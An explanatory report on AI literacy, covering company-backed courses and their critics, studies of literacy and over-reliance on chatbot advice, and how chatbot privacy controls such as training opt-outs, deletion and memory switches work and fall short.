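| *Living with AI* | Scottish government | A charity | Anyone in Scotland |

The programmes with the most ambitious targets tend to be backed by AI companies. This may be because companies are good at reaching people, or only because they can afford to promise more. The targets measure how many people take a course, not whether it changes how they use AI.

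### The charge that company courses teach adoption

On 8 July 2025, the same day as the American union's announcement, a group of British academics and campaigners sent their government an open letter organised by Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data. They asked for "accessible and independent materials" and for teaching in different communities that would cover more than "how to adopt and use AI". They wanted what many educators call critical AI literacy, which includes asking whom a system benefits and whether to use one at all.

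Carmi and colleagues, who helped to write the letter, argued after the AI Skills Hub opened that its courses train people to be better workers and customers. They could find nothing on people's rights, on how to negotiate with an employer that introduces AI, or on when to refuse it. They also report that the website listed some courses that no longer existed, some that cost thousands of pounds, and some that were wrong about British law.

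This reflects a suspicion that companies that pay for lessons may be recruiting customers. Carmi and colleagues quote an internal Google slide about getting the company's products into schools, which came out in an American court case: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia blame governments as much as companies in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, the essay that describes the Finnish and Scottish courses. They argue that Britain had no national programme, so people relied on materials from businesses with an interest in making AI look attractive.

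The motive is real, but it doesn't prove the lessons are bad. Carmi and colleagues do not compare the 14 courses lesson by lesson, and write only that the critical topics "seem to be absent". The critics have interests too. Duarte's charity makes AI literacy courses, and the proposal would have the government give more support to organisations like it.

Governments and companies have a reasonable case for working together, most of all because companies can reach so many people. A charity that runs workshops in libraries may teach a few thousand people a year, while Microsoft and Google can show a course link to hundreds of millions of users. Companies also give their courses away, which saves ministries money. Finally, they know their products. A university can take a year to approve a new module, and by then the product's menus may have changed and the model may no longer have the weakness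 in arithmetic that the module warns about.

A company has up-to-date knowledge of its product, so it makes sense to let it explain where the settings are, but that doesn't justify letting it decide what else the course covers. A provider knows best how it uses its customers' chats, for example, but has an obvious reason not to dwell on it. A company's course would be useful, regardless of who paid for it, if it included a recent failure of the company's own product, the steps for keeping chats out of training, and some tasks for which the product is a bad choice, all of which are easy to check for.

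Company involvement also does not determine what a framework contains. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work on the OECD and EU school framework, and technology companies have long been among its main donors. One member of the expert group worked for the computer maker Lenovo until March 2025. The framework still includes the lesson on chatbots that try to keep people hooked. Rowe also stresses that pupils should learn when not to use AI, and that refusing can be a responsible choice. Public bodies led the project, and thousands of outsiders could comment on a draft. As far as Carmi and colleagues could discover, the British courses had nothing comparable. The government said it had consulted experts and unions, but did not name them.

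Independence also affects whether people believe what they are taught. Carmi and colleagues cite a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, in which 84 percent of the public feared that the government would put its partnerships with big technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. People with that fear are unlikely to trust what a supplier teaches about the risks of its own chatbot.

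### Whether literacy shifts the blame to users

A more basic objection is that even an excellent, independent course can give companies a reason to blame the people who took it. Suppose a bank teaches its customers to recognise calls in which software imitates a relative's voice. A customer who has taken the course falls for such a call, and the bank refuses a refund because the customer should have known better. The customer is then worse off for having taken the course, despite knowing slightly more.

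In 2008 the law professor Lauren Willis argued that lessons on mortgages and pensions could not keep up with the products' complexity, but allowed people to blame borrowers for bad loans and made regulation seem less necessary. AI services change faster than mortgages and are harder to inspect, since a borrower at least receives a contract that a lawyer can read.

Research on human oversight supports the same conclusion. Tadimalla and colleagues cite the argument that rules which put a person in charge of an automated decision can shift blame to someone who has no real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A nurse who has 30 seconds to approve each recommendation from an AI system is in this position, and a certificate in AI literacy would only make the nurse easier to blame.

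Only the user can catch some mistakes. The lawyer who filed invented citations could have looked them up and had a professional duty to do so. No regulator can read every court brief before it is filed, so people should be taught to check their sources, even if that makes it easier to blame them when they don't. A fair rule is to hold users and providers responsible for what each controls. Users can reasonably be expected to open a source when the answter matters. But they can't reasonably be expected to guard against a retention policy they cannot check or a model that changed overnight, and telling them to "stay vigilant" about such things makes them responsible for the provider's job.

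Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia answer the objection differently. They argue that literacy gives the public the power to make institutions change, so it should lead to more regulation rather than less. One of their examples is the British government's reversal over A-levels, the exams that decide university places. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of Covid-19, the regulator in England used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and the government dropped the algorithm's results within days.

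The example shows that the public can successfully challenge an algorithm, but it is weak evidence that AI literacy courses work, since probably few of the protesters had taken one. They succeeded because each pupil could compare the grade with the teacher's prediction, the regulator had published its method, and everyone knew which minister was responsible. People who use a chatbot seldom have any of these advantages, and teaching alone cannot provide them.

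## Checking whether AI literacy changes how people use AI

A course in AI literacy is worth taking if people use AI better afterwards. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual hope that people who know what AI can and cannot do will make better decisions about when to rely on it. But people don't always act on what they know. Many drivers, for example, know the speed limit and still break it. Researchers therefore need to measure knowledge and behaviour separately, but some studies measure only how much people think they know.

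### Self-ratings and tests

The simplest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) asked Estonian pupils to rate, on a four-point scale, whether they felt better informed about "how ChatGPT works" just after reading a text about it. Longer questionnaires also rely on self-rating. SNAIL has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use, and MAILS covers nine dimensions.

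Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured AI literacy with two multiple-choice tests that have right answers. The 25-item test includes questions on the term for a model making a prediction from new data (inference) and where data in "the cloud" is stored (at a large server farm). The 17-item test has one question for each of Long and Magerko's competencies. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the questions, and the researchers chose the most representative. One asks which of four things AI does not power, and the answer is a basic calculator. Somebody who guessed every answer would average 7.5 on the longer test and 4.25 on the shorter one.

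Tests can be wrong too. The 17-item test gives a point for answering that AI systems "are programmed by computer code" and none for "programmed using data". A person who has learned that a model's behaviour is determined by data could easily choose the second answer and lose the point. The longer test includes a question on an American health privacy law, and a correct answer to it is little evidence that somebody understands a chatbot. Neither test has people judge whether to believe a chatbot's answer.

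Self-ratings and test scores can differ because people compare themselves with different standards. An office worker who writes good prompts may rate their knowledge five out of five, while a programmer who has seen how much there is to learn chooses three. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2020 survey in which most Australians understood AI well enough, even when they described themselves as lacking knowledge. Yet Loakman and Lin removed AI practitioners from their own survey if they rated their knowledge below three out of five, a rule that would exclude experts who underrate themselves and keep beginners who overrate themselves.

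Self-ratings are especially weak evidence of whether a course worked, because people who have just taken one have a reason to report that they learned something. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) used MAILS to measure AI literacy in university courses. It tested what students could do without the AI only through three scored knowledge questions in one of the courses.

### Why people who know less may be keener

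In seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. Before running the studies, they had asked others what they expected. In an online sample of 301, 64 percent thought that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 senior executives at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at the better-informed customers.

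The first study compared 27 countries. It measured literacy with an index of AI "talent" built from job titles, online programming activity and coursework. It measured willingness to use AI with an Ipsos survey that asked people whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Average agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another. Adjusting for life expectancy, education, income and growth reduced the difference to about 4 points. This is the weakest of the seven studies as evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI.

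The other six studies tested individuals. The table gives the change in willingness for each extra right answer. Because the tests and scales differ, it also gives an approximate correlation, calculated from the published t statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) and its degrees of freedom:

r = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

| Participants | Test | What they rated | Change per extra right answer | Correlation |
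|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | 25 items | Using AI for written assignments, 1 to 5 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17 items | How often they had used AI in six months, 1 to 5 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans | 25 items | AI or a human for five tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 items | General readiness for AI products, 1 to 7 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 items | AI or a human for 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
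| 1,006 panel members, "human" tasks | 17 items | AI or a human for ten tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| The same panel, other tasks | 17 items | AI or a human for ten tasks, 1 to 7 | +0.08 | +0.11 |

In the study with the strongest link, people who answered 18 questions correctly on the literacy test were about one point less keen on AI, on a seven-point scale, than people who answered 8 correctly. Literacy accounted for about 10 percent of the variation between people in that study and half a percent in the study with the weakest link. These are real patterns in large groups, but nobody could use them to predict what a particular person will do.

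Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. They asked 1,006 Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those who scored lower on the test agreed more, and seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly 10 to 30 percent of the link between knowledge and willingness to use AI. A later study also measured feelings of awe and found similar support. In that study, people who knew less were slightly keener to use AI even though they thought it was less capable and feared it more. This counts against two simpler explanations, that they think AI is more capable or that they fear it less.

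If people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical, that link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The last study tested this by randomly giving each participant either ten tasks that seemed to need human qualities or ten that didn't. In news, for example, the first set included writing an opinionated editorial and the second included checking facts and sources. People who knew less were again keener on AI for the first set, but people who knew more were keener for the second. Five extra right answers went with a preference for AI 0.6 points lower in the first set and 0.4 points higher in the second. So knowing more about AI does not seem to make people wary of it in general.

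These studies cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them less willing to use it, because the researchers measured literacy and never changed it. People who already dislike AI may read more about its faults. Careless answers may also have strengthened the pattern. In the study of past use, the average answer was about 1.8 out of 5, so anyone who clicked at random would have looked like a heavy user who had failed the literacy test. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, and the result for students held when they left out the 42 percent who failed one, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

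The pattern can also reverse at work. Loakman and Lin found that most AI practitioners used chatbots and coding models in their jobs, while fewer than 30 percent of the public used any AI in theirs. Their sample came partly from university mailing lists and Reddit, and practitioners' jobs give them more reason to use such tools.

In a summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully and colleagues warn that education "may inadvertently dampen adoption". Lower adoption is a problem for someone selling AI, but a public course has not failed if some of its students decide they don't need a chatbot. Willingness to use AI also doesn't measure skill in using it. A person who finds AI magical and uses it for birthday poems is in less danger than an expert who trusts it with a contract.

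### Confident people and logic problems

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested whether people know how well they have done with AI's help. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools, with ChatGPT on the same screen, and required at least one prompt per problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Fifty-nine percent of participants described relying heavily on it, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer.

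Participants then filled in the SNAIL questionnaire. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more, and this became the paper's best-known finding. But the correlation was only 0.21, or about 4 percent of the variation. The questionnaire's other two parts, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear link with overestimation.

Because the literacy scores were self-ratings, the finding may partly show that people who think highly of their knowledge of AI also think highly of their logic. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no relation to the number of problems people solved. A test with right answers could have separated knowledge from confidence and might have given a different result.

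In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a small bonus for estimating their own scores accurately, and this time some worked without AI. The group with ChatGPT got 13.3 right and estimated 17.1. The group without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four points. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so the headline of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes too far, at least for this measure. The researchers did not give SNAIL to the group without AI, so it remains unknown whether people who rate their AI knowledge highly would overestimate themselves just as much without AI.

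### What people do after a lesson

To find out whether learning about AI changes behaviour, researchers have to teach some people and not others. Puppart and Aru did this with 36 pupils in their last year of school. A randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it. The rest read only the text's general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles. Each came with a suggested answer from ChatGPT, and half of these answers were wrong.

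Pupils who had read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, though not about its limitations. They accepted 49 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37 percent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19 percent, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of the suggestions but no better at telling which ones were wrong.

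The trial was too small to support the claim in the paper's title that the lesson "does not reduce" over-reliance. From the published figures, the 95 percent interval for the change in accepting wrong answers runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, which does not rule out a useful improvement. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, though with simulated AI systems instead of a chatbot.

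A simple way to separate suspicion from good judgement is to subtract one rate from another:

discernment = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

A person who believes everything or nothing scores zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of different ways to present AI advice, shows why this matters. Three-quarters of the advice was right. People followed 68 percent of the right advice and 56 percent of the wrong advice with one design, and 77 and 65 percent with a richer design. Their decisions matched the quality of the advice more often with the richer design, but only because they followed more of both kinds and most of the advice was right.

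The most encouraging result comes from a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils aged 13 to 15 how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes. The pupils then practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the test. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils were not told that half of these prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

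Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 percent for those who did not. When workshop pupils used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. Questionnaires about pupils' views of AI and their awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict any of these results.

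The table applies the discernment formula to all three studies. For the French pupils, "right" means a good prompt and "wrong" a poor one.

| Study and group | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discernment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, short introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 |
| Puppart and Aru, full text | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| Clerc and colleagues, no workshop | 79% | 67% | 13 |
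| Clerc and colleagues, workshop | 74% | 52% | 23 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one design | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer design | 77% | 65% | 13 |

The workshop pupils' apparent advantage with prompts could still be due to chance, but their advantage in judging answers was statistically significant. Which classes attended depended on school timetables rather than random assignment. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than the 76 who took both. Still, two hours of practice with feedback may well help more than four minutes of reading.

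Telling people to be suspicious of AI is a poor substitute for AI literacy. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments in which people sorted images with help from an AI that became less accurate over time. Encouraging people to distrust the AI did not improve their results and tended to worsen them.

How a lesson describes AI may also matter. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe that the models could have intentions or remember things. People who saw the machine video, which explained how the models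 generate text, were no less inclined to believe this than people who saw no video.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a task in which participants used a model to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video relied less on answers that contradicted themselves. This is some evidence that a short explanation of how a chatbot works can change behaviour. But readers can see a contradiction in the answer itself, and most invented facts appear without one.

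In another experiment, people learned how language models are trained by playing the part of one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that the 141 people who did this rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, so the fall can't be attributed to the exercise.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the United States and Britain compare three chatbots' advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. When participants later considered new tasks, they chose no adviser 12 percent of the time for a consultation, 27 percent for drafting a message and 38 percent for letting a chatbot act for them. So people were more careful when the chatbot had more control. But the dilemmas had no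 right answers, so the study could not show whether anyone relied on the advisers too much. Participants also reported their own AI literacy at the start and had no lesson, so even a strong link between literacy and caution would not have shown that one caused the other.

None of these trials tested whether people remembered a lesson for long. Puppart and Aru tested their pupils immediately, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. When Chen and colleagues repeated a trial nine months later, the videos still worked, but this doesn't show that the original viewers remembered them.

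### What a convincing trial would measure

A better trial would start with enough people. In Puppart and Aru's study, pupils' rates of accepting wrong answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 29² ÷ 10² = 132 people

Puppart and Aru's two groups had 19 and 17 pupils. A trial that assigns whole classes needs more pupils than one that assigns them individually, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. With classes of 25 and a typical correlation of 0.1 within each class, it would need about 450 pupils, or 18 classes, in each group. The control group should have a lesson of the same length on something else, so that novelty and attention affect both groups equally.

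In the trial, researchers should test people's knowledge with questions that have right answers, then watch them use a chatbot. Participants should answer each question themselves before they see the chatbot's advice, so that researchers can tell when the advice changes their minds. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this method with 46 doctors. AI raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 percent. Doctors adopted the AI's answer 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

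The doctors resisted only 35 percent of the wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92 percent when it did not. This raises doubts about courses that tell people to look for sources, and it conflicts with the finding by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. A trial should therefore record whether people open a source and whether they notice when it does not support the answer.

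The proportion of wrong answers also has to be realistic. In Puppart and Aru's trial, ChatGPT was wrong half the time. If pupils behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, the full text would lead them to reject about 17 more correct answers and accept about 0.4 fewer wrong ones for every 100 suggestions. That might be worthwhile if the question were about mixing medicines and rejecting an answer meant phoning a pharmacist, but for homework it would mostly waste time. A trial should therefore account for the consequences of each kind of mistake, including the time people spend checking.

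The researchers should test everybody again after three months, preferably on a newer model, since the old one may no longer be available. They should also measure whether a lesson changes what people reveal to a chatbot or which data settings they choose, which none of these trials recorded. For a simple test, they could give each participant an invented medical letter containing a name, an address and a date of birth, ask them to get a plain-English summary from a chatbot, and count how many remove those details before pasting it in.

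## Using opt-outs, deletion and other controls

Users don't need the provider's help to remove the name, address and date of birth from a medical letter before pasting it into a chatbot. Most other precautions are settings on the provider's computers, so a user who asks the provider to stop doing something usually has to assume that it has stopped.

### Seven controls and what they leave running

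| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Training on future chats | Storage, safety checks, training on chats the user rates | No |
| Temporary chat | History, new memories, training | Storage for days or weeks | Only that the chat is missing from the history |
| Memory switch | Replies that draw on earlier chats | The chat history, and sometimes the saved memories | Partly, by experiment |
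| Deletion | Other people with the account seeing the chat, and most storage after about 30 days | Copies kept for legal or safety reasons, copies no longer linked to the account, finished models | Only on the screen |
| Data download | Nothing | Everything | It is a partial check in itself |
| Legal objection | A use of personal data that the company cannot justify | Other uses, finished models | No, but a regulator can |
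| On-device processing | Sending the text to the provider | Anything else the app sends | Mostly |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists several things that ChatGPT's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", does not cover. Codex and voice mode each have their own training setting. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, even when the switch is off. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only to one browser, so someone who opts out on a laptop has to opt out again on their phone.

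Companies also differ on whether opting out covers old chats. Once a Claude user opts out, Anthropic excludes both stored and new conversations from future training runs. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations. A ChatGPT user who is worried about last year's chats therefore has reason to delete them as well as opt out, though OpenAI may keep copies it has already separated from the account.

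Temporary chats in ChatGPT do not create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user turns personalisation off at the start. OpenAI may keep these chats for up to 30 days. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one, which OpenAI can train on if the main training switch is on. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives a retention period of 72 hours for the equivalent chats in Gemini, and human reviewers may still help check them for safety.

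Memory switches are easy to misunderstand. According to Microsoft, turning personalisation off in the older Copilot app made Copilot forget its saved memories. In the app released in August 2026, turning memory off leaves the saved memories in place until the user deletes them. Someone who learned how the older switch worked could easily assume that the new one also deletes memories.

Users can at least test a chatbot's memory switch by mentioning an invented pet tortoise in one chat and asking for present ideas in another. If the tortoise comes up, the chatbot is using earlier conversations. The company may still have stored the first chat even if the tortoise doesn't come up.

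The same test hardly works for finding out whether chats were used in training. A user could type a made-up phrase into several chats and ask next year's model to complete it. A correct completion would be good evidence that the chats had been used, but a failure wouldn't show that they hadn't, because one conversation among billions usually has too little effect on a model to detect.

A data download shows users what a company has linked to their account, and how much. People with a personal ChatGPT account can request one in the settings, while those on a business plan have to ask whoever runs the workspace. But Google keeps the chats its outside reviewers see separate from users' accounts, so a download would presumably miss those copies.

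European data protection law also lets people object to some uses of their data. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Google takes objections through its help centre or a menu under each Gemini reply. For posts on its social networks, Meta has an objection form for people in Britain and the EU but no simple switch, and Americans effectively have no opt-out, according to the newsletter article *Your Data Are Training AI, and Silence Counted as Yes*. The article advises keeping the confirmation, because Meta has told some objectors they may have to object again for a later training run.

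On-device processing is the easiest control to check. If a feature still works in aeroplane mode, the model must be on the phone. The app could still send a copy of the user's data once the connection returns, so a thorough test would also monitor what the app transmits. A whole chatbot can run this way, but only with an open-weight model and a suitable computer.

### How the main chatbots compare

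Copilot has become an exception to the usual default of training on personal chats. Microsoft does not use prompts, replies or files from the new app to train "foundation models", and its privacy controls page lists no setting for turning training on or off.

| Chatbot | Training on personal chats | What continues when training is off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On at the start | Training on rated chats and Daybreak sessions, plus anything allowed by the separate Codex and voice settings |
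| Gemini | On for adults in 2025, according to King and colleagues | Use of anonymised data, and of the last 24 hours of chats if the user sends feedback |
| Claude | Switch already on in the 2025 pop-up for existing users | Use of chats flagged by safety filters to improve safety models |
| Copilot, new app | None for foundation models | Personalised advertising and sharing with Bing, Edge and MSN, each with its own switch |

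Companies can use chats for more than training, as Copilot's row shows. Microsoft can use a conversation about a holiday to choose what MSN and Bing later show the same person. Someone who mainly dislikes being profiled may prefer a service that trains on chats but does not use them to personalise adverts.

Opting out also means giving up more in some services than in others. ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their chat history. In Gemini, one setting, "Keep activity", controls both, so anyone who refuses training loses the record of future chats and the connection to Gmail and other Google Workspace apps. ChatGPT used to tie history to training in a similar way. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues based on interviews with 19 chatbot users, criticised designs of this kind. The interviewees' mistaken ideas about how chatbots worked also kept them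 from seeing the risks.

Another easily missed exception in Google's notice is that Gemini's settings do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Whether this matters depends on how well Google anonymises the chats, which users cannot check.

### Which controls people find reassuring

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what such controls mean to people who tell chatbots about their feelings. The researchers, mostly at Duke University, first audited 87 chatbot apps from Apple's App Store and found nine kinds of control. They started with the most popular apps and added random batches until two in a row contained no new kind.

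They then surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant considered four of the nine controls, one at a time, and rated how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected it to be.

The table compares six controls with the ability to delete a conversation. The figures are odds ratios, calculated from the study's statistical model as

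odds ratio = e^β

where β is the control's estimated effect. Suppose a person has an even chance of giving deletion a certain rating or higher. An odds ratio of 0.31 cuts that chance from 50 percent to about 24. Figures of 0.7 or more are not clearly different from 1.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
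| Delete account and data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Chat that is not saved | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Extra login check | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Memory switch | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| On-device processing | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Deletion reassured people most. On-device processing, which limits what the provider receives, and the training opt-out, which limits what it learns from, did much less to reassure them, partly because people were confused about both. Some participants thought on-device processing would make the chatbot faster or let them continue a conversation on another device. Others did not know whether training affected only their own chatbot or everybody's. Twenty-four participants understood the training opt-out but resented it, because they learned from it that the company could profit from their distress.

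The published ratios compare a training opt-out with deletion, so they do not show that an opt-out makes people less willing than having no control would. It may have raised willingness, but by less than deletion did. The participants also imagined a new chatbot on an ordinary day, and might choose differently when upset.

Deletion may be popular because users can see it work against the people they had in mind. Many participants worried about a partner, relative or friend picking up the phone, and someone who does so cannot read a chat that has gone from the history. One participant said, "The only protection here is protecting your AI girlfriend from your wife." Users cannot see whether the chat has also gone from the provider's servers.

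About a third of participants doubted that the controls would work as promised. A third said that controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open, and 40 people expressed both views. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving people more control led them to reveal more, sometimes at greater risk. A delete button could have the same effect if it encourages people to type things that a reviewer reads before they are deleted.

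Mistaken beliefs about the law add to the problem. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in 2024 with 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants wrongly believed that HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, protected their chats as it would a session with a therapist. The recruitment adverts avoided the word "privacy", so the study did not simply attract people who already worried about it. The sample is too small to show how common the belief is, but people who hold it have little reason to look for an opt-out.

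### Why the starting position decides so much

In the 2026 survey, 14 percent of the people asked about the training opt-out had used one for emotional conversations. If about 157 people (four-ninths of the sample) saw that question, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 9 to 19 percent. If 1,000 accounts started with training on and 14 percent opted out, 860 would remain available for training.

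What would happen if training started off depends on two things. One is w, the share of people who would rather keep their chats out. The other is q, the chance that somebody who dislikes the starting position actually changes it. Then

accounts in training, if it starts on = 1 − w × q

accounts in training, if it starts off = (1 − w) × q

Suppose 70 percent of 1,000 account holders would rather keep their chats out of training, but only 14 percent opt out. Then one in five of those who object has changed the setting (q = 0.2). If training were off by default and the same fraction of the 300 willing users turned it on, only 60 accounts would be available, compared with 860 when training is on by default, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

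The 70 percent is invented, and providers could suggest a lower number. The opt-out rate alone cannot rule out that only 14 percent of people mind, in which case everyone who minds has already opted out and the current default suits the rest. But it seems unlikely that the other 86 percent made a considered choice, because many of the survey's participants did not understand what the control did, and most of the ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues surveyed considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Providers could help settle the matter by publishing how many of their users opt out.

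A company can avoid relying on a default by making every user choose between two equally prominent buttons, which would bring q close to 1. The pop-up from Anthropic (2025) did this only in part, because its switch was on by default.

### Reports of a switch that came back on

An opt-out also has to stay in place. On 9 and 10 September 2026, people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reported that ChatGPT's training setting had turned itself back on. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), from The AI Downside, a website that collects criticisms of AI, describes the discussion. One person had made a note of opting out and later found the setting on again. Another noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

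In a separate complaint that week, a developer argued that the design of OpenAI's two opt-outs, a switch in the app and a request through its privacy portal, made it look as if using only one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false", saying that either is sufficient. An OpenAI employee responded to the reports of switches turning back on by saying that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but did not explain what the users had seen.

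These are recollections from people who chose to comment, and they do not show that OpenAI reset anyone's choice on purpose. A setting might have failed to carry over when a subscription changed. Some people may have opted out while signed out, or mistaken the Codex setting for the main one. Users had no log they could check to find out which explanation was right. A dated list of every change to a privacy setting would be easy to provide and would have settled most of the argument. Until there is one, the best substitute is a screenshot of the setting.

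### Why a model cannot simply forget

Opting out and deleting both act on stored text. A finished model no longer needs the text, because training has already changed its weights.

The effect of one chat is hard to remove because every step of training starts from where the last one ended. Imagine a model with a single weight, which begins at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it receives:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (example − old weight)

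If the examples are 4 and then 10, the weight moves halfway to each, from 0 to 2 and then to 6. If somebody then asks to have the 4 removed, subtracting the 2 it added would leave the weight at 4, but a model trained only on the 10 would have ended at 5. The results differ because the first example also changed the size of the second step. In a real model, it changes billions of weights over a very large number of later steps.

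Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only fully reliable method is to retrain the model without that data, which is far too expensive to do each time somebody closes an account. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed. A developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This method suits a simple classifier better than a chatbot, which benefits from training on all the data together.

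Developers can also adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. This is quick, but the model may still contain the material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that some models appeared to have lost most of what they were supposed to forget. Storing the weights less precisely, a routine way to make models smaller, brought much of it back.

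In 2024, experts told ABC News' *One Tech Tip* that it was probably too late to remove data that had already gone into chatbots. This is still true for ordinary users in 2026. Neither OpenAI's opt-out nor Anthropic's removes data from a model that has already been trained. The practical harm from one chat is usually small, since a model is unlikely to repeat text that appeared only once in its training data. The chat's influence also fades as companies replace old models, provided they leave it out of the new ones.

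### When a court overrules the delete button

A provider may also be unable to keep its promise to delete data, as happened to OpenAI under the court order of 13 May 2025 in the New York Times' copyright case. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered deleted chats, temporary chats and the output of OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI had previously kept the last two for 30 days. The order could therefore affect somebody who had never opened ChatGPT but had pressed a "Summarise" button in another company's email app.

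The newspaper asked for the order because it wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, and people who used the chatbot to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. But the order affected many users, and no setting could exempt them.

OpenAI's court-ordered duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep some of what it had already saved. In June 2026, one OpenAI help page still had a notice that legal developments might affect retention, but the notice was gone by August. Another court could make a similar order against any provider. A policy of deleting chats after 30 days limits how much the provider holds when an order arrives, but does not protect anything the user types afterwards.

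### Whether the law should require opt-in

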